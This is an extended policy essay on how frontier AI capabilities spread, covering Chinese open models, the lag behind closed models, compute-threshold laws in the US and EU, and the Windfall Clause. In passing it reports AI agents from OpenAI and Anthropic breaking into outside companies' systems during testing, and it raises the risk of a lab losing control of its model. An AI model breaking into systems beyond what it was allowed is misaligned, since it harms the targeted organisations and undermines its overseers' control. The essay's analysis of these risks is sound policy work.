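The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted open weights from its export controls. That made sense if the weights worth protecting were closed and American. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged American companies to release open models so that other countries would build on American technology. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, two weeks later, but on Epoch AI's index it scored five points below an Alibaba model from the previous month. The plan relied on American companies being willing to release their best models openly, and Meta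 soon stopped doing so.

Most participants in the 2026 debate assume that Chinese labs will continue to publish models close to the frontier. That could turn out wrong too. The labs might stop because they want to charge for their best models, worry about misuse, or need Beijing's permission under its planned export rules. If they did stop, a government that had already repaired its hospitals' software would have lost little by doing so.

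### Kimi K3 and the labs behind it

Moonshot's Kimi K3 surprised the U.S. tech industry in July 2026, according to *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026). It came first in Arena's ranking of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), and Arena's head said it might be the biggest release of the year. In August, Kimi K3 had 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 63 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 61.

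Moonshot's rank came as a surprise, but any government watching Chinese AI closely would already have known about the company, which had released four strong open models since July 2025.

Investors had not foreseen the change either, and even with a lot of money at stake, they could not tell for more than a few weeks which Chinese lab would be ahead. Fortune reports that Z.ai's shares had risen more than 1,100% by mid-July, and at times the company was worth as much as Starbucks, though its revenue the year before was $106 million. After Kimi K3 came out, Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days, but within a month its GLM-5.3 had tied Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

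Kimi K3 was also less dangerous than its general scores suggested. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes, which gave models 41 tasks that involved attacking well-defended software. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any command on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

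GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap in August. On Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% at finding known security flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It scored 54.4% at exploiting flaws, well behind Mythos 5's 78% but more than twice the 24.4% of its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

Z.ai made all of these gains by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Another organisation with enough chips and suitable practice tasks could have started from the same weights. It might not have matched Z.ai's engineers, but it would have skipped the most expensive stage of training. A list of possible developers therefore has to include many organisations that could not have trained GLM-5.2 themselves.

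### Six days without a known developer

On 20 August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use models from many companies. The model was free. Its listing did not name the developer and said only that an unidentified provider would keep users' prompts and the model's answers. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that the leading guess was Z.ai, but that one analysis of how the model divided text into tokens pointed to Microsoft.

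Programmers used Ox Alpha anyway, and it became the most popular model on OpenRouter, with more than double DeepSeek's usage, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*. On 24 August a research firm, CTGT, published evidence that the model came from Z.ai. CTGT had sent it eleven short texts, including Thai, Arabic and emoji, and counted how many tokens each one became. All eleven counts matched Z.ai's GLM-5 family. Ox Alpha also returned an unusual error message known from Z.ai's models.

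Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that the model was its own, The Next Web reports, crediting Bloomberg. It then released the weights as GLM-5.3-Flash, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Z.ai had also tested GLM-5 as "Pony Alpha" for a few days in February (CGTN, 2026). Alibaba and Xiaomi also released models in 2026 without at first claiming them. An anonymous test lets a company see how programmers judge a model when they aren't influenced by the company's reputation, and the mystery brings publicity.

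For six days, users could not look up the developer's safety promises or tell which country's laws applied to it. If the model had helped someone break into a hospital's computers, investigators would not have known which developer to question, though they could have asked OpenRouter, which presumably knew who was supplying the model. A law could require every marketplace like OpenRouter to verify who developed the models it offers, without anyone having to predict which developer might try to hide.

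That wouldn't help if somebody put anonymous weights on a file-sharing network. CTGT's method wouldn't always help either, because it compared Ox Alpha with models that Z.ai had already released. An unknown developer's first model would match nothing. A model that somebody else had built from GLM-5.2 might well match Z.ai's models, because the test identifies a family of models, and a family can have many developers once its weights are public.

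Monitoring Nvidia's chips might not have revealed the developer. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai, Chinese-made chips handled every request during the test, but this doesn't establish which chips it used for training.

The episode was short because Z.ai wanted the credit. Most companies eventually claim a successful product, since they can't build a business on one that nobody knows is theirs. An intelligence service or a criminal group would have no such reason to come forward.

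### How far open models lag

How much warning everyone else gets depends on how long open models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI measures this by matching the best open model available on each day to the most recent closed record-holder that was not significantly better. To allow for error, it recalculates its index many times from random samples of the test results and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

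The lag averaged four months between January and May 2026 by this method, or six months if the open model's main score has to be higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was about three months. The lag may not have grown, though, because the earlier estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and came from a slightly different method.

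Another analysis from 2026 used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to match scores first reached by closed models. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models train on public questions or close imitations of them. The private figure could be somewhat too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies sometimes run the models badly.

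Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index when it appeared in October 2026. A week later, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index, about 60% of which relies on private questions or answers. The model fell to ninth place, and the gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12, according to *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026). That comparison counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot did not plan to publish its weights until 4 November. Pearl quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who thinks the drop reflects Chinese labs' lack of interest in mathematics and science. Both this lack of interest and the switch to private questions and answers could partly explain the drop.

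Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first model that reasons before answering, and 4.8 months to match the first reliable agent. This delay can shrink while the lag behind the current leader stays the same, because the leader has advanced by the time the others catch up. Cloutier and colleagues also found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

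*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the open model, released in June, was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025. In cyber capability, it was similar to a closed model from February 2026.

| Measurement | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
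| Epoch AI, same period, stricter test | 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, public ones | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private ones | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 cyber capability | About 4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, first reliable agent | 4.8 months |

These measurements all leave out the time a closed model exists before its release. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, about 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. Adding 114 days to a lag of four months gives nearly eight months between a capability's first appearance and an open equivalent. The measurements miss still more of the gap when companies keep models internal.

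While a company keeps a model secret, only people who know about it can use that time to prepare. A hospital can't plan for a capability it hasn't been told about, even if an open model with the same capability is still a long way off.

### Using the time

If a capability spreads within months, measures aimed at its first developer mainly delay its misuse. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. This can hold back an attacker until an open model can do the same work. The safeguards Z.ai puts on an open model such as GLM-5.3 won't last, because users can remove an open model's refusals with little loss of capability, as Anthropic wrote in a report on GLM-5.3 that Pearl quotes.

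In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner argued that each AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce after a leading lab first achieves it, so keeping it from everyone else would require increasingly intrusive controls. She thought it better to expect the capability to spread and to use the time before it does, which she called an adaptation buffer, to prepare.

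Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had described what the preparation might involve in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, given how far it has spread. A society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them, or remedy their effects. For cyberattacks on hospitals, that could mean prosecuting the gangs responsible, repairing the software they exploit, and keeping backups so that doctors can return to work quickly.

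In 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, argued for resilience as a hedge against losing the AI race. The argument holds whichever country is more likely to win, because American power stations would need protection from a Chinese model if China led, and from a stolen or carelessly handled American one if it didn't.

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on when defenders can start. Suppose an open equivalent appears *L* months after the first developer finishes its model. Defenders learn what the model can do after *a* months and then need *T* months to prepare. They are unprotected for

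*a* + *T* − *L* months,

or not at all if the result is zero or less. With a lag of eight months, a four-month wait before defenders hear about the model and six months of work, they are exposed for two months. If they hear after one month, they finish a month early. Delaying the open model by three months would help just as much, but that requires the cooperation of every lab able to build it, whereas the first developer can warn defenders on its own.

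Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is long enough to fix some urgent flaws in widely used software, but too short to protect a hospital that takes six months to install the fixes. Still, a company outside the White House accord gave this warning voluntarily, which is encouraging for anyone hoping the practice might become normal.

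Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, guardrails on Anthropic's models blocked the company from using them for its defence, so it turned to GLM-5.2 instead, The Next Web reports. A month earlier, security researchers had worried that the same model would make advanced hacking much cheaper (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). They may also have been right, since a model that finds flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and whoever acts on the flaws first has the advantage.

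A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should worry less about guardrails and export bans and prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. That is probably right about cyber capabilities over several years. But if open-weight models trail the frontier by four months and defenders need six to prepare, a control that adds two months to the lag could prevent a lot of damage, even though it would eventually fail.

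### Harms that spread faster than defences

Adaptation works best against harms that people can repair or recover from fairly quickly, which rules out some of the worst harms. Suppose an open model could help a small group design a new pathogen. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and a regulator first authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. Those eleven months are longer than any estimate of the lag in the table. Vaccine makers also could not use the buffer to start early, because they would not know which pathogen to expect.

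The buffer also doesn't protect against harm that the first developer causes. If a company loses control of its most capable model, or uses it to seize power, the damage may be done before anyone else has a comparable one. Measures aimed at the leader have to work for that kind of risk, because defences planned for several months later can't make up for their failure.

Toner's argument against nonproliferation is therefore weakest for the few capabilities that could kill very many people. Even expensive attempts to slow their spread may be justified, such as removing the most dangerous biological data before training. This makes an open model less useful to an attacker, although someone with the missing data could later train the model on it. Every lab that publishes the weights of strong models also has to remove the data, so this approach has the weakest-link problem that adaptation was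 supposed to avoid.

A partial answer is to build slow defences before any model has the capability. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Governments can stockpile good masks and improve ventilation in hospitals and schools. None of this requires knowing which pathogen will be used or which lab's model will help design it. Ventilation takes years to install, far longer than the buffer, but it also reduces ordinary flu, so a government that starts now will benefit even if no attack comes.

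## Laws that apply to any developer above a threshold

Ventilation protects people regardless of which lab's model an attacker uses, but it doesn't make the lab more careful. Governments have to place duties on developers to do that, and since 2023 several have tried to do so without naming particular developers. Their laws apply to every developer whose model exceeds a threshold on some measurable trait, usually the amount of compute used to train it.

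A law that applies to any developer above a threshold can cover a company that nobody had predicted. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and one of them belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco, which few people in 2023 would have put on a list of AI developers.

Lawmakers chose compute because it can be quantified and because more of it has usually produced a more capable model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) adds that a developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and so knows by then whether the law will apply. Nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists. However, governments still have to rely on the developer's own figure because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither the European nor the American rules came with an independent way to check it.

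### The tests in American and European law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵, so the general threshold was meant for the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The following month, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have crossed the general threshold.

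The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate models below the threshold that are as capable as those above it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with any companies under common control, had revenue above $500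 million in the previous year.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and publish basic facts about each new model. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. This turns a voluntary practice into a legal duty, although each company still writes its own rules. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

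Two other states have copied most of California's law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 brought it into line with California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales.

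Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026. It is the first state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but most of it takes effect only in January 2027. All three states' laws define a frontier model by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG. The shared threshold makes compliance easier, but it also means that a dangerous model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside all three laws.

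### Whom the revenue test leaves out

According to a California Assembly analysis, the sponsors of California's SB 53 narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions. The statute says that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this may require more legislation.

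Revenue is a sensible measure of whether a company can afford compliance staff, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Safe Superintelligence has promised to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence. If it keeps that promise and has no large affiliate, it could train the world's most powerful model without having to publish a safety framework in California. Z.ai, with $106 million in revenue, would also have avoided the heavier duties, however much compute it used.

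### Why a fixed number goes out of date

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which helps the largest developers too. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, but by then the companies with the biggest budgets had moved on to harder problems.

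Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will then take

10²⁶ / 3^*t* FLOP after *t* years.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, far below the American threshold and just above the European one. After three years it will take 3.7 × 10²⁴, below both. A developer that still uses 10²⁶ FLOP after two years will get a model that would take 9 × 10²⁶ with today's methods.

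A threefold fall each year is realistic. DeepSeek's V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and was clearly better, yet took less than a sixth of the compute, a fall of nearly threefold a year. Some of that fall may reflect learning from other models' answers. Pilz and colleagues report that in image recognition, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. At that slower rate, the compute needed for a capability would take 2.5 years to fall from the American threshold to the European one, instead of 2.1.

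A threshold can therefore work well for overseeing the leading developer and badly for overseeing everyone else. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders to reach dangerous capabilities first because of the performance effect, and conclude that overseeing those companies addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". For a weakest-link risk, the access effect matters more, because a model good enough to help design a pathogen is about as dangerous whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. A more advanced model might help defenders, but Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker.

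Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to capability. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that works through problems before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI thinks the figure was probably below 10²⁵. Part of the model's ability came from the computing power it used while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count.

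Even the amount of compute used to train a model is open to dispute. Developers often use one model to generate training data for the next, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether that compute should count. They ask the same about failed runs that engineers restart and about models that might keep learning after release. A company close to the threshold has an obvious incentive to choose the answers that keep it below.

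### When a proxy stops serving its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter, calls a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose. A proxy is an easily measured stand-in for what lawmakers care about. A misspecified rule can be overinclusive, covering things it was never meant to cover, or underinclusive, missing things it was meant to cover. Compute thresholds are especially prone to misspecification because they rely on two proxies, with compute standing in for capability and capability for danger.

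The closest precedent is the American limit on exports of supercomputers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine able to perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that the government raised the limit six times, and by the end of 2000 it was 85 billion, 436 times the original. By then, anyone could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could have worked. The government still kept this type of limit until 2006.

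In another of their cases, Congress guessed wrong about which product would matter. In 1992 it expected digital tape recorders to become common in American homes, and it passed a detailed law requiring their makers to pay royalties to the music industry. The law excluded recordings on computer hard drives. When portable MP3 players arrived, a court ruled that the law didn't cover them because they copied music from computers.

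AI thresholds can become overinclusive and underinclusive at the same time, because cheaper chips and bigger budgets push more unremarkable models above the line while better methods let dangerous models stay below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the unremarkable models, but it would also let more dangerous ones escape. Some researchers have proposed raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would exempt Aramco from the presumption of systemic risk, but also Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open model of its day.

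Bullock and Winter recommend that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, review it often and let an agency update it quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, also recommends that governments be ready to replace the metric itself, not just the threshold's value. SB 53 follows part of this advice. It states its purpose, and from January 2027 a state department must recommend any changes to the definitions each year, favoring simple tests that outsiders can verify. But the department can't make those changes itself, so the legislature would have to pass another law even if a new training method made the threshold useless.

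### How many models the thresholds will cover

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds. Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation also known as GovAI. They projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets:

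| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| At least a tenth of the largest run so far, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its list of 33 models above 10²⁵, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, fits Kumar and Manning's forecast for that year. Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models belonged on the list.

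These totals make the regulators' job look harder than it is, because the 33 models came from only twelve developers, and OpenAI made eight of the models. Kumar and Manning also note that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model that its developer trained and offered only in another country, such as China. But they did not count companies that modify someone else's model, and the rules might cover those companies too.

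### Testing the alternatives on three developers

Researchers have proposed several replacements for a fixed compute threshold. They are easiest to compare by checking whether each would cover three developers that a planner could easily miss: DeepSeek when it released R1 in early 2025, a hypothetical spin-off of ten engineers who leave a large lab and cheaply build a strong model by distillation, and a foreign company that puts its model weights online but has no office or customers in the country making the law.

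| Test | DeepSeek, early 2025 | Small spin-off | Foreign, downloads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No | Only if the model is large |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | No | No | Probably not |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Probably not | No | Only if the company is large |
| Dangerous or frontier-level capability | Probably | Yes, once tested | Yes, but hard to enforce |
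| At least a tenth of the largest training run | Narrowly no | No | Only if the model is large |
| Duties on cloud and chip suppliers | No | Perhaps | No, if it trains on its own chips |

DeepSeek falls below the compute thresholds because V3, the base for R1, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the European threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was also below that threshold.

Under SB 53, if the spin-off's engineers fine-tune someone else's open model that was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the result seems to count as a frontier model, because the original training is part of the total. But a frontier developer must itself have used that much compute, so the engineers apparently have no obligations under the law.

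Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This law could address risks that have little to do with any one model, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a secret training method. It would also cover o1-mini, since OpenAI made it. They expect the leading companies to change much more slowly than the leading models. The record since 2023 supports them, as one of the same three companies has always held first place on Epoch AI's index.

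A spending test also improves on a revenue test because it would cover a lab like Safe Superintelligence once the lab spent enough, even if it had nothing to sell. A company might try to avoid the test by splitting into pieces that each spend less than the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. But those rules would not cover the ten engineers, because they are independent of their old employer.

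DeepSeek's total spending is unknown, but the costs it has published for training V3 and R1 were far below $1 billion, even including the price of the chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating the largest companies would still be necessary if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, but they concede that it might not be enough and that they have no very good answer for the other developers. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, which is similar to the argument for adaptation.

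A law could cover any model that tests show can do dangerous things, rather than relying on proxies for capability. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several published tests, so a test of general capability would probably have covered DeepSeek. It could also cover the spin-off, whose model is strong regardless of its cost.

A threshold based on dangerous capabilities requires somebody to test for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that developers will avoid looking for such capabilities if finding one brings legal duties. An early version of SB 1047 tried to avoid this problem by covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that nobody released a model trained with that much compute that year, so officials would have had no model to compare others with. The legislature later replaced the clause with a requirement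 that the model cost more than $100 million to train.

Before that change, a model had to meet only one of the two tests, so the capability test widened the law. Afterwards it had to meet both, so the cost test could only narrow the law. The EU kept the wider form, since the Commission can designate a capable model that took little compute to train. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that it will do so often. The EU's AI Office has few staff, and Caputo thinks the regulators have probably been relying on having only a handful of leading companies to watch. If so, the law formally applies to any developer, but below the threshold it depends in practice on a list of leading companies, and planners have got such lists wrong before.

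**Following the frontier.** Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that rises with the largest training run to date, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The number of new models it covers stays near 15 a year, which would suit a regulator with a fixed budget. At the end of 2024 the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold would then have been about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and V3 would have fallen below it by about a third.

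The larger problem is that one company's spending would determine everyone else's duties. Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so its release would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month, took roughly 3.4 × 10²⁵. After the next update to the threshold, a new model of that size would no longer have been covered, even though it would have been no less dangerous than before and one of the three leading companies had just released one.

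Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as the most readily available form of monitoring. Programs that analyse such data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work. Governments could also require cloud companies to check the identity of large customers, as banks do, and to warn officials when a customer's use approaches a legal threshold.

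Supplier duties would give officials some notice of a developer they had never heard of, as long as it rented its chips from a company under their authority. They would also let officials check developers' own figures. But a customer can avoid notice by splitting a training run among several cloud companies, and a company with its own data centre does not appear in any cloud company's billing records. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster in China. The 2023 executive order would not have covered a cluster of that size even in the United States, because it required reports only on clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. DeepSeek's reported figures imply that its processors together averaged about 7 × 10¹⁷ during training.

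The spin-off might rent too few chips to attract attention, but if it distils a closed model, the model's owner can notice the very large number of questions it sends. Nobody else sees the questions if it distils an open model on its own computers.

### What the EU can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with tens of billions in sales, the maximum fine is hundreds of millions of euros, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

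The rules apply to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the provider is based. This gives the Commission power over American companies with many European customers and Chinese companies that want them. The Commission has much less power over a developer that only publishes weights. It can order the developer to withdraw the model, but it cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded, and it may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no money or staff in Europe.

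The EU AI Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but it exempts open-source models that do not pose systemic risk. A foreign developer whose open model stays below 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have nobody in Europe for the Commission to contact, unless officials notice the model and designate it as posing systemic risk.

The Act does not cover some models, including those that a developer offers only in other countries and those that serve only military purposes. Whether it covers a model that a company is still testing is less clear. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after the break-ins by their AI agents during testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates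 OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could not fine OpenAI over a model that breaks into a Parisian company's computers during a test in San Francisco, although it could fine OpenAI over a model it sells in Paris.

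## Agreements made before the winner is known

Not knowing who the key actors will be usually makes planning harder, but it could make agreement easier. For example, a compute threshold might be much easier to agree on before anyone knows which companies will be large, because a company that already trains large models can work out what the threshold will cost it and lobby accordingly.

### The veil of uncertainty

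Constitutional economics studies how people choose the rules they will live under. James Buchanan, one of its founders, argued that people find it easier to agree on a rule when they can't tell which side of it they will be on. Economists call this ignorance the veil of uncertainty. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals* discusses the argument as it appears in Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan's *The Reason of Rules* (1985).

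The philosopher John Rawls had asked people to imagine not knowing their place in society, but in Buchanan's version the ignorance is real. According to Econlib, his standard example is liability for accidents. A driver knows a lot about herself, but not whether she will cause an accident or be hurt in one, so she has a selfish reason to want a rule that treats both sides fairly.

Suppose three AI labs consider a rule that whoever wins a $900 billion prize must give 30% of it to the two losers, split equally. A lab with a one-in-three chance of winning would pay $90 billion on average and receive the same amount, so the rule costs it nothing on average and protects it against ending up with nothing. A lab with an 80% chance would pay $216 billion on average and receive $27 billion, so it will probably refuse.

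The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that real constitutions come about this way. In Bet On It's *Magna Carta Club*, he argues that most constitutional rules are about "permanently locking in existing political advantages". Such agreements are harder still for AI, because uncertainty about who will win is greatest early on, when many of the companies that will eventually matter do not yet exist and can't sign anything.

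### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The share depends on how a firm's annual profits compare with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket:

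| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profits.

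For a firm signing in 2019, this was a distant possibility. O'Keefe and colleagues gave the firm a 1% chance of ever earning such profits, assumed that it would then owe $488 billion every year forever, and discounted future payments at about 10% a year. The promise then cost $649 million in 2019, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (A rate of exactly 10% gives closer to $1 billion.)

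The low expected cost also matters legally, because American courts judge a company's donations by what managers could reasonably expect when they made the commitment. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year the company was valued at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. Paying him that much outright in 2005 would have been absurd, but granting the options was a reasonable gamble.

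The promise becomes far more expensive as it becomes clearer who might win. Suppose a firm in 2026 has a 25% chance of earning the same profits from 2035. With the same yearly payment and a 10% discount rate, signing costs it about $520 billion, more than 500 times as much as in 2019. Under the Clause, the firm gives up a tenth of the windfall in both cases. But in 2019 the windfall was too remote for most shareholders to count, whereas investors in a leading lab in 2026 may be investing mainly for the chance of it.

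O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two common objections. The first is that governments should tax the profits instead. They concede that this might be better, but reply that the Clause needs only the firms' consent, not a political majority, and can send money abroad. The second is that firms will avoid paying. A signatory might use accounting tricks, such as moving its profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or it might break the contract. Careful drafting and monitoring would help with the tricks, but O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the Clause alone probably can't stop a firm that is determined not to pay.

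Firms that never sign are a harder problem. The Clause should leave signatories able to compete with them, which is one reason for charging nothing below 0.1%. But investors also consider future profits, and might prefer a lab that will never owe the 50% rate. And even if every AI company had signed in 2019, the Clause would not have covered Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, which were founded later, unless somebody had persuaded their founders to sign.

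### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Sharing the prize might also make companies less reckless, because losing would be less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores this by adding the Clause to an older model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the older model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities describe their situation:

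- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's value is random, with every number from 0 to *µ* equally likely.
- Safety, *s*, is the team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

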